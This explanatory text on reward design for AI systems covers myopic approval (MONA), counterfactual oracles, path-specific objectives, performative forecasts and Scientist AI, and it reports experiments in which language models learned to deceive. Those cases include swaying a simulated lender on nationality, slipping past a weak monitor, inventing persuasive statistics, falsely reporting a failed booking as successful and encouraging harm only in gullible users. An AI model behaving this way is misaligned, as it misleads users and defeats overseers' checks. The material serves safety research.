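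This result matters for the distinction between output-directed and world-directed objectives. The model was frozen and the correct decisions existed before the system wrote anything, so the developers could compute the score from the summary and existing facts, and no real lender read the summary. But the calculation included a simulated reader, so it rewarded summaries for influencing that reader. Keeping real events out of a score is therefore not enough to stop training from teaching a system to influence people. Scoring an answer as if nobody read it is one attempt to avoid this.

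The café planner could learn something similar. Suppose developers give its market survey to a frozen model that plays the owner and makes the business decisions, then score the survey by how much cash the café takes in its opening months. A survey that makes gift vouchers sound popular could lead the simulated owner to sell them cheaply for quick cash. The survey would then score well, and every sentence in it may still be true. If a real owner read the survey and rated how useful it was, the voucher passage would probably raise its score very little.

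A follow-up analysis blurs the line between one-step and multi-step hacking. The researchers compared each trained model's decisions, based on its own summaries, with those of a frozen model that read the same summaries. Early in ordinary training, the trained model had little advantage, which suggests that its summaries could sway any reader. The advantage later grew, which suggests that the model had learned to write summaries that it could use better in its own second step than another model could. Myopic training is designed to prevent this kind of coordination, but with a simulated reader, the model can still learn to write summaries that sway any reader.

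The experiment used one language model from 2024, a two-step task, and data that made nationality unusually valuable. It shows that this way of building approval can fail, but not how often it would in realistic work.

### From the owner's forecast to the real café

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of building approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The order depends mostly on how closely approval is tied to the outcome the agent achieves. Suppose the final score is again the cash the café takes in its opening months, and the developers have to decide how to rate the market survey.

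1. The owner predicts how she would finish the job herself. She gives the survey a high mark if it would help her write a plan. She would never think of a voucher sale, so a passage that prepares the way for one earns nothing.
2. The owner predicts how useful the survey will be to the system, without seeing what the system does next. She can now reward an hourly count of passers-by that she would not know how to use herself, as long as she can see why it would help.
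3. The owner asks a more powerful predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on the result. Traders who notice that the survey will lead to a voucher sale will bet on high takings. The owner will then reward the survey without knowing why they did.
4. The owner uses the survey to run a café in a realistic simulation, or in real life, and its takings become the approval. If the survey nudges her into selling vouchers, it scores well even though she doesn't realise she has completed a trick.
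5. The system finishes the job in a realistic simulation. It can choose the voucher sale itself, so the incentives are close to those of ordinary training. The main protection is that it gains nothing from anything the simulation leaves out, such as a particular bank manager's weakness for flattery.
6. The system finishes the job in the real world, and the owner uses the café's actual takings to calculate approval for the survey. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning, and MONA brings no benefit.

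The loan experiment with the frozen model is an example of approval based on outcomes under someone else's policy, where the survey or summary is rewarded for what another decision-maker does with it. Farquhar and colleagues expect the best choice will often be the owner's prediction of how useful the survey will be to the system, and they used this kind of approval in their main experiments. For similar reasons, they criticise hindsight simulation, in which judges see a simulated outcome before rating.

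Predicted-outcome scoring therefore covers methods with different risks. An owner and a prediction market could both forecast £30,000 in takings for the same survey. The owner can explain the steps behind her forecast, and she would probably lower her mark if one of them were a voucher sale. The market gives her only a price, which reflects whatever the traders noticed, including things she would object to.

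The order is still a proposal and could change with the details. Farquhar and colleagues left mapping it out in a realistic setting to future work. For example, an owner who is easy to charm might give worse approval than a careful research team that reports its reasons, even though her own forecast ranks as safer.

### A forecast that misses the method

Filan pointed out that approval is most dangerous when a judge can foresee success but not how it will come about. She will then reward a hack because of the result she expects. If she does not foresee the success, she has no reason to reward the hack's first step, and if she understands the whole route, she can reject it.

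He gave the example of an AI system that sets up a company. The judge can see that the structure will bring in large profits, but not that the profits depend on something she would condemn. The same can happen when a system hands work to another program or person that is good at reaching a target. In the café case, the plan might have the owner hire a consultant for a share of the opening takings. The owner can reasonably predict that takings will rise, but she hasn't approved anything the consultant will do to raise them.

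Filan also imagined a system that designs chemicals and happens to produce one that is slightly toxic and makes people feel good. The judge imagines taking it, realises she would then approve of the result, and gives it a high mark now. Training could move the system towards stronger versions of the chemical without the system having any long-term plan. Lindner could not rule this out in this example. He said the outcome was influencing the approval and that the designer has to avoid this, but he had no general method for doing so.

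Lindner thought judges would usually be at one end or the other, because someone who can predict the future well will normally notice a bad route. That is plausible for a person who imagines a plan step by step, but less so for a statistical forecaster. For instance, the reasoning-test scores in Nigeria helped predict which firms would survive, but they didn't describe anything the firms would do. If developers trained a similar forecaster on the text of plans and used it as the judge, it could correctly predict high takings without indicating how the plan would produce them.

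### Learning to approve

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, began testing some of these choices in the grid game, first checking the data that the MONA team had released. In one set of runs, agents with ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval never hacked and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. This check confirms what the released data contain, but it didn't involve independently repeating the full training runs.

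Heath then replaced the perfect approval with learned approval. One simple model estimated the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the score was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best of these runs, the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

The lack of hacking is hard to interpret because the agent succeeded so rarely that it had little opportunity to hack. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance, or it might bring the hacking back. Heath did not test approval from simulated outcomes, so the results provide little evidence about the more outcome-dependent half of the order.

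### Plans the judge cannot follow

MONA reduces the risk from plans that people don't understand by giving the system no reason to learn them, even when they are very good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no human judge would have foreseen its value.

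A MONA system can still do better than its judge. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward an expert could expect after each action, a system that optimizes MONA's objective perfectly earns at least as much reward as the expert. The system may find a better next step than the expert would have, even if both evaluate the resulting position the same way.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the loss might be smaller than the example suggests. Commentators found the 37th move strange but took it seriously once they saw it. Some unusual opening moves also start to make sense after a player looks ten moves ahead. Filan suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval and measuring how far it could surpass that player. Because Go has a clear winner, the experiment could measure this without relying on the amateur's opinion.

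Lindner was optimistic about harder work too. He said he finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and often recognises great ideas that he would not have had himself. So he thought his feedback could train a system to do research much better than he does.

The evidence on research ideas is less encouraging. Si and colleagues found that reviewers' ratings of written proposals had little relationship with the ratings given after someone had carried out the work. Recognising an exciting idea is easier than having one, but predicting whether it will succeed may not be any easier. In the Nigerian competition, experienced judges could not predict which plans would do well either. If developers trained a café planner on the approval of such judges, MONA could prevent it from setting up later hacks, but the planner could still write plans that impress judges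 and fail at the usual rate.

Better approval also costs money, and a prediction or a research project for each step could easily cost more than the computing MONA saves. However, Lindner said that in some experiments the approval helped agents discover good first steps sooner. Developers can reduce the number of judgments by making each step longer, but a longer step gives the system more room to hide something. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the longest step that people can evaluate accurately. An owner who can assess a survey, a budget and a lease separately may miss a connection between them in a single 60-page plan.

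In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems and advised developers to improve their monitoring first. They warned against including a weak monitor in the reward during ordinary training, because the loan experiment showed that a model can learn to get past one. They compared this to using a weak antibiotic, which leaves the most resistant bacteria alive. They expected MONA to become more valuable as systems find strategies that people cannot evaluate, because the harm from a bad strategy may then outweigh the benefit of a good one.

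Filan raised the case of a business system that proposes a strange plan which a simulator predicts will do very well. A judge who does not understand the plan can refuse to approve it. Refusing avoids a hack if the prediction comes from a flaw in the simulator, but if the prediction is correct, it teaches the system to stop proposing one of its best ideas. The judge may be unable to tell which has happened.

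## Scoring by what would happen if the output were used, or never read

Counterfactual scoring rewards different things depending on which hypothetical case the designers specify. If they score a deliverable by what would happen if someone acted on it, it gets credit for its effects on people. Scoring it by what would happen if nobody ever read it removes that credit, but suits only some kinds of deliverable.

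### If someone carried the plan out

Designers can score a café plan by the profit it would bring if a competent owner followed it exactly. Because the score assumes she follows the plan, a plan gains nothing by persuading her to. Ngo and Yudkowsky debated a planner for made-up situations that would score plans in a similar way.

Once she has started, though, any profit the plan produces raises its score, including profit that comes from influencing the owner, who goes back to the plan whenever it leaves a decision to her. Suppose one of those decisions, after a year, is whether to keep working without a salary. Wording that keeps her hopeful raises the café's profit, and so the plan's score, even if she would be better off closing and taking a job.

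Calculating the score inside a model does not remove these routes, as the MONA experiments showed with a simulated lender. Designers could instead pay owners to follow plans and record the results. This would make the scores more accurate, but the objective would be world-directed.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People act on forecasts as well as plans, so a forecast can cause harm even though it only describes what will happen. If the local newspaper predicts that a café will close within a year, the café's suppliers may demand payment in advance, and the café may then run out of cash and close.

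Perdomo and colleagues formalised this problem mathematically in *Performative Prediction* (2020). According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they showed that when predictions inform decisions, they change the outcome being forecast. They also proposed performative stability, a fixed point at which forecasts match the outcomes that follow when people act on them.

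Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a point that moves one step left or right at a time. Its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A forecaster could keep the point near a chosen target by announcing 75% whenever the point is to the left of the target and 25% whenever it is to the right. The forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, since the point would move right 75% of the time when the forecaster said 75%. Comparing the forecasts with the results would therefore not reveal the steering.

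Accuracy therefore does not show that a forecast was harmless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can meet a demanding standard of calibration and still have the highest possible performative risk, which is its average error once its forecasts have affected the outcomes. In a hypothetical town, readers trust the newspaper so completely that a café's chance of surviving becomes whatever the newspaper says. A newspaper that always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.25, the largest possible in this town. It could cut the error to zero by saying 0% or 100%, so training it for accuracy would push it towards forecasts that guarantee each café's failure or survival.

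In the setting of *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), a model influences an outcome only through its prediction, so two models that give the same prediction have the same effect. A 60-page plan that ends with a profit forecast can also influence people through everything else it contains.

### An answer that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed a way to score forecasts that doesn't reward a system for influencing people. They define an oracle as an AI system that can only answer questions. They deliberately assumed a worst case, in which at least one possible answer would lead the oracle's users to release it, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An intelligent oracle would therefore give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but also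 any incentive to answer usefully.

Their counterfactual oracle works as follows.

1. A user asks for some measurable quantity F, such as the café's profit next year, and the oracle gives an answer o.
2. With a small probability, an erasure event E hides the answer from everyone.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then does the user read the answer.
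4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close its answer was.

The reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means that its average value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign.

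The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer cannot change the café's profit. In symbols, E[F | E, o] = E[F | E], so the best answer is the expected profit if nobody reads the answer. An answer that tricked the user into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because the reward is already fixed at zero by the time she sees it.

The café example shows how this changes the incentive. Suppose that without a forecast the owner would open the café and make £10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of £20,000. She would still open it after a forecast of £10,000, but a forecast of £0 would frighten her out of opening, and she would then make exactly £0. The table gives each forecast's expected squared error, in thousands of pounds squared.

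| Forecast | Scored after she reads it | Scored only when nobody reads it |
|---|---:|---:|
| £10,000 | 400 | 400 |
| £0 | 0 | 500 |

Ordinary scoring favours the forecast that stops her from opening the café, because it makes the future easy to predict, while counterfactual scoring favours the honest forecast. The counterfactual score still depends on real profits, but not on anything the answer caused.

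The design needs an automated system that the oracle cannot manipulate. The system receives the answer even when people do not see it, so an answer that exploited a bug in the system could earn an undeserved reward. Users must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Otherwise, the first oracle's best answer would take into account that users might read the second one's forecast, which brings back the influence the design was meant to remove.

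Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of its forecast profit. The network learned only from forecasts that nobody saw, and its error on those fell to zero.

The network's forecasts were still wrong when people read them. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the network learned to answer 6. When people read that forecast, the company earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Because the network predicted only what would happen if its forecast went unread, users had to work out for themselves how their reaction would change the result.

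This is an advantage for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If an oracle says that the café will run out of cash in March and the owner arranges a loan in February, the forecast was useful but turns out wrong because she acted on it. Ordinary scoring would penalise it, while a counterfactual oracle's score would not depend on her response.

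### A plan has to be used

Unlike a forecast, which can be right even if nobody reads it, a café plan can succeed only if someone uses it. If the system hides three plans from the owner, she will do whatever she would have done anyway, so all three will get the same score. Hiding them removes the incentive to manipulate her, but also the effect the designers wanted to measure.

Armstrong and O'Rourke come close to this limit when they discuss medicine. They say that asking an oracle whether a treatment will work is informative only if someone actually tests the treatment when the answer is hidden. This is possible because the doctor already has the treatment and the oracle only forecasts its effect. If the oracle had to design the treatment, its answer would be the recipe, and nobody could test the treatment without following it.

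How serious this is depends on the deliverable. A program can check a proof that no person has read, and a computer with no outside connections can run unread code. An automated laboratory could make a molecule and test it on cells without a chemist seeing its structure, although trials in patients would involve people. A café plan can be carried out only if an owner, a lender and staff each read part of it.

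The owner could avoid this problem by writing the plans herself and asking a counterfactual oracle how much each would earn if she followed it. She would then have to follow a plan whenever its forecast was hidden. With 1,000 plans and a 1% chance that each forecast is hidden, someone would have to open about ten cafés, including some that looked hopeless. If people refused to open the hopeless ones, the oracle would never be scored on such plans and would have no incentive to forecast them well.

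### Counting some routes and not others

Designers can try to exclude only those effects of a plan that they object to, instead of cutting off all of them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) divide the world into a robust part and a "delicate" part. Something is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

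A path-specific objective scores an action as if it had no effect on the delicate part. Let a be the action, ā a default action, and Z(ā) the state in which the default action would leave the delicate part. In simplified form, the score is

U(a, Z(ā))

which is the total reward the action would bring if the delicate part were in that state. The action gets credit for routes through the rest of the world, but none for routes through Z.

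Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path would give 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent's reward is calculated as if the person stayed on the path whatever the agent does, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent will use the short path. The rule stops the agent from moving the person as a means to an end, but still lets it respond to where the person is.

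Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. The system earned a reward for each click. Users became more interested in whatever it showed them, and those who clicked came back more often. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but allowed the system to earn users' loyalty. To calculate the score, they froze the preferences at their starting point, applied a simple rule for how preferences would change, or simulated a system that recommended articles at random. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before.

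Preferences still drifted, as they did even when the system actually recommended articles at random. Removing an incentive to change something does not prevent changes that happen as a side effect. The method therefore makes a system safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it. They note that stability is hard to prove.

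For the café, designers might treat the lender's beliefs as delicate and score every plan as if it came with a standard, honest loan application. Hiding last year's losses would then not raise a plan's score, but neither would a clear, truthful explanation of why those losses were unusual, because it also works by changing the lender's beliefs. To reward the explanation but not the concealment, designers would have to distinguish beliefs the facts support from beliefs they don't, which would require someone who knew the facts.

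Customers are a harder case because a menu in the window, a free sample and a fake review all bring people in by changing what they believe or want. If designers excluded every route through customers' minds, almost nothing a café does would count. The law on fraud and false advertising is a partial guide to which routes are legitimate, but it helps less with a plan that exaggerates the owner's talents to keep her motivated. Farquhar and colleagues accept that deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical choice, and that drawing the causal diagram is difficult in real settings.

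### Three plans under six rules

The scoring rules can favour different plans, as in this example with invented numbers. The owner used to run a coffee stall, which lost money last year. She needs a loan and will make nothing if the lender refuses.

- The sound plan would make £40,000 with the loan. It admits the losses, so there is a 60% chance that the lender approves. It is blunt about the risks, and there is a 50% chance that she follows it.
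- The misleading plan would make £36,000. It hides the losses from the lender, which raises the chance of approval to 90%. There is again a 50% chance that she follows it.
- The flattering plan would make £30,000. It is honest with the lender, who has a 60% chance of approving. It tells the owner that she has a rare gift for business, and there is a 95% chance that she follows it.

| Scoring rule | Sound | Misleading | Flattering |
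|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conformance: items met in the bank's template, out of 20 | 19 | **20** | 19 |
| Approval: the owner's mark, out of 10 | 6 | 6 | **9** |
| Predicted or realised outcome of giving her the plan | £12,000 | £16,200 | **£17,100** |
| Counterfactual: she carries it out | £24,000 | **£32,400** | £18,000 |
| Counterfactual: nobody reads it | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Path-specific: she carries it out, and the lender responds as to an honest application | **£24,000** | £21,600 | £18,000 |

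The template asks for a profit in the previous year, and only the misleading plan appears to show one. The third row multiplies the profit by the chance of a loan and the chance that the owner follows the plan. An accurate forecast would match the average of real results over many owners, and both would give these figures, so using good forecasts instead of real results would not change which plan scores highest. The fourth row leaves out the chance that she follows the plan, which removes the benefit of flattering her but not the benefit of misleading the lender.

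Only the path-specific rule picks the sound plan, and only because the designers thought to exclude the lender. A fourth plan that relied on fake reviews and would make £45,000, with a 60% chance of a loan, would score £27,000 and come first under that rule, because nobody excluded fake reviews. The choice of rule matters less when one plan is far better than the others. If the sound plan would make £80,000, it would come first on every measure of profit except the one that assumes nobody reads the plan.

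### Asking only for forecasts

People could instead write the plans themselves and use the AI system only to forecast how they would turn out. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed such a system, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its world model generates theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a given question. The café owner could describe a plan and ask how likely the café would be to survive for three years if she followed it.

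Scientist AI separates the fact that someone wrote a statement from whether the statement is true. For example, a landlord's brochure that calls a street busy is evidence about the landlord as well as the street. The proposal also gives the system no memory between questions and trains it on fixed data, so it cannot gain by changing the world. Each question should have one correct probability, so the system cannot choose among answers to influence anyone.

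*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* recognises that self-fulfilling forecasts could bring this choice back. One remedy is to ask for the probability assuming that the answer has no influence, for instance because someone deletes it immediately. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a similar version of the counterfactual oracle, in which erasures happen only in the model the system plans with. Nobody has to hide real answers, but users have to trust the system's reasoning about a case that never happens.

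The assumption also has to be consistent with what the system knows. The conditional probability P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X) is undefined if the assumption X is impossible. Training could not then favour one answer over another, so the system might give any answer. The proposal is to reject questions that rest on impossible or extremely unlikely assumptions.

In their later work on Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues set out a requirement they call consequence-invariant training. Developers may train the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they may not use those effects to reward it or to choose between saved versions of it. If the café closes after a gloomy forecast, the closure can enter the data for a later training run as an ordinary event, but it cannot count in favour of the predictor that caused it.

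They also say how the system should choose a forecast that people will react to. Let Q be the predictor's probability for an event. The system should release a value q for which

q = Q(event, given that people see q)

There may be several such values. If the owner would give up after seeing 20% but work harder after seeing 80%, both forecasts might come true. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the forecast with the lower risk of harm. Even so, the choice of forecast still affects what happens to the café.

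The main safety theorem of Bengio and colleagues concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would cause too much harm even behind a safety check that withholds risky answers:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

They group predictors by how well they do on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to harm 100 users it would have to miss 100 dangerous replies to each of them. If each miss had an independent 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

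The theorem follows easily once C and R are small, so the argument depends on whether they are. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice, and that their theorem does not assume the independence used in the example. They offer no experiments. They also acknowledge a gap in the formal version of their requirement. In the example of the moving point, the formal requirement rules out a predictor that steers the point towards a target on one side, but it would allow one that always steers the point back to the centre.

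Their guarantee covers only the predictor, not whatever people build around it. *AI Safety* (2026) so treats Scientist AI as one layer of a larger system. Other software in that system compares Scientist AI's forecasts with preset safety limits before allowing an action, and independent checks verify the result.

### Ten bits of selection

The obvious objection is that whoever chooses between the plans now does the optimizing. If the owner asks for a profit forecast for each of 1,000 plans and picks the plan with the highest, she and the predictor have together done what a planner does, which is to find the plan with the best predicted effects. That plan may well be the one that misleads the lender.

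The objection is correct, but the amount of optimizing matters too. We can measure selection in bits, where one bit halves the number of options. Picking one plan out of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking the best of 1,000 applies

log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits

or about ten. This is enough to find a plan that is better than 99.9% of those on offer, but not enough to find something extremely rare. Suppose that only one plan in a billion, or about 30 bits, would manipulate everyone involved without any of them noticing. If people wrote the 1,000 plans without aiming for this, the chance that even one of them would do it is about one in a million.

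Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on a similar limit in a second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. Users do read these answers, and the oracle's reward depends on what happens next, but the answers are meant to be too short to carry a dangerous message. To choose between research projects, for example, users could fund the oracle's pick along with another project chosen at random, and reward the oracle for how much better its pick did. A choice from 1,024 answers carries ten bits. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against splitting such a choice between two five-bit oracles, because each could supply half of a dangerous message. They make an exception if users can check the first answer before asking for the second.

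The number of bits measures only the selection in the final choice. If an AI system trained on predicted profit wrote the 1,000 plans, its training may already have applied far more selection, and manipulative plans may no longer be rare among them.

A person can also choose a plan on grounds other than its forecast profit. An owner who sees that the misleading plan has the highest expected profit can ask how likely the lender would be to approve the loan if the lender knew about last year's losses. The forecast would drop from 90% to 60%, and she would learn where the extra profit came from. This works only if she thinks to ask, so forecasts leave her with much the same task as the designer of a path-specific objective. But she only has to do it for one plan, which she can read, while the designer has to anticipate every plan.

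That advantage disappears if a program chooses. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* concedes that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent, even by accident, by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers. A program could do something similar with plans by repeatedly keeping the best of 1,000 and generating 1,000 variations on it. Ten rounds would need only 10,000 forecasts but could apply up to about 100 bits of selection, and the owner might see only the final plan.

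## What happened when language models were trained on approval, simulated effects or sales

Researchers have trained language models on scores based on approval, simulated effects or sales, then measured something the score left out. The experiments differ mainly in how many of the downstream consequences the score includes.

### Approval from a reader in a hurry

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. They collect people's ratings of outputs, train a "reward model" to predict such ratings, and train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training improves outputs or only makes them look better. They chose tasks with known right answers so they could tell the difference.

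In one task, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one that imitated people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit and another that imitated visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots.

In the other task, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek Coder wrote programs. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, but they had noticed that their evaluators usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

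People then judged outputs from before and after training. The 35 people who evaluated answers had three minutes for each. The ten students who evaluated programs had ten minutes for each and could run the code.

| Task and score | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
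| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they show that its wrong outputs had become more convincing. On the question task, the trained model kept its arguments consistent and invented statistics that evaluators found persuasive. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds against 540), so they had not become careless.

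Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests. Correctness then improved, and the wrong outputs misled people far less often. The trouble came from using a judge, or a stand-in for one, who missed many errors. Leaving out consequences did not cause it, since every score in this study depends only on the output. A bank that trained a system on the verdicts of lending officers who had three minutes per café plan could expect similar trouble.

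### Approval from users

Thumbs-up ratings from users are free, while paid evaluators are expensive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asks for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. The simulated users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

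In another setting, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. The researchers then limited this behaviour to some users, whose background details suggested they were gullible. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem.

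Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests. Using another model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler manipulation.

The researchers designed the simulated users to like harmful replies, so the results show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real users rate this way. They argue that a small minority would be enough for a model to learn the same behavior.

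METR (2026), a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that AI agents working on ordinary hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no cases where agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The finding does not show which part of the agents' training caused the deception and overreach.

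### Rating the advice after the purchase

If people approve of advice because they wrongly expect it to turn out well, developers could show them how it turned out before asking for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, a customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chose between three products. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features.

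The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as advisers. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. With immediate feedback, it chose the conversation it preferred right after deciding what to buy. With hindsight feedback, it first received more information about the purchase's simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues measured how well the customer actually did. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable purchase, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid £500 when the cheapest suitable television cost £400 would score 0.8.

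When the researchers trained Llama 2 on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while their real score fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have been better off buying nothing. In one conversation, this model falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the televisions did.

The researchers then recruited 200 people online, gave each person a requirement, and had them shop with two trained versions of Llama 3.

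| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The difference between the two advisers appeared after customers learned what they had bought, so a company that looked only at the first row would think the advisers were equally good.

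The reasoning behind the method can be put in a simplified form. Let x be the chatbot's advice and a be what the customer does next. Let P(a | x) be the chance that she does it after reading the advice, u(a) how well it turns out, and û(a, x) how well she expects it to turn out. The two scores are roughly

immediate score = Σ P(a | x) û(a, x)

hindsight score = Σ P(a | x) u(a)

where each sum is over everything she might do. A false claim about a television can raise û, because it changes what she expects. It can't raise u, because the simulator works out the result without relying on what the chatbot told her.

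### The route that hindsight leaves open

P(a | x) still depends on the advice, so the chatbot can gain by steering the customer towards whatever scores well. This is harmless if u measures what she wants, but if u is wrong, training will favour advice that steers her towards choices that score too highly.

Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight mainly for this reason. In their loan experiment, a model learned to sway a simulated lender towards decisions based on nationality because its score rewarded such decisions. They accept that their own method, MONA, cannot prevent flattery within a single reply. They prefer to keep outcomes out of the judge's ratings and address flattery through scalable oversight, which gives human judges better ways to evaluate AI outputs. They argue that this would be safer for future systems far more capable than people.

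Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator give the chatbot no reason to distort anything, because those errors don't depend on what it says to the customer. This is a good answer to the worry that a chatbot will talk the simulator into a favourable result, but it doesn't deal with errors that are there from the start. If the simulator wrongly treats a certain television as having 8K resolution, a chatbot can score well by selling it to everyone who asks for 8K.

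Each team built an example that suits its side of the argument. Liang and colleagues had a table of every product's features, so they could calculate u correctly, while Farquhar and colleagues deliberately gave their loan data a flaw. Neither experiment shows how often a realistic measure of outcomes would contain errors that a model could exploit.

Ratings given after a user has acted on advice can also come too early. In one of the settings that Williams and colleagues built, the user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and may then do it. Users who did so had a good experience and gave the chatbot's later replies higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the dangers, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. The ratings reflected only the pleasant first effects of the advice. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic,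 but a café owner who rates her business plan after a busy opening week would make a similar mistake.

### Messages that win over an audience

Many companies care about a different effect, which is whether the customer buys. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each read two messages and chose one.

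Training made the majority's choice more likely. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages against their sources for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained models equally.

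| Task | Model | Wins against untrained model | Misleading or false before | Misleading or false after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
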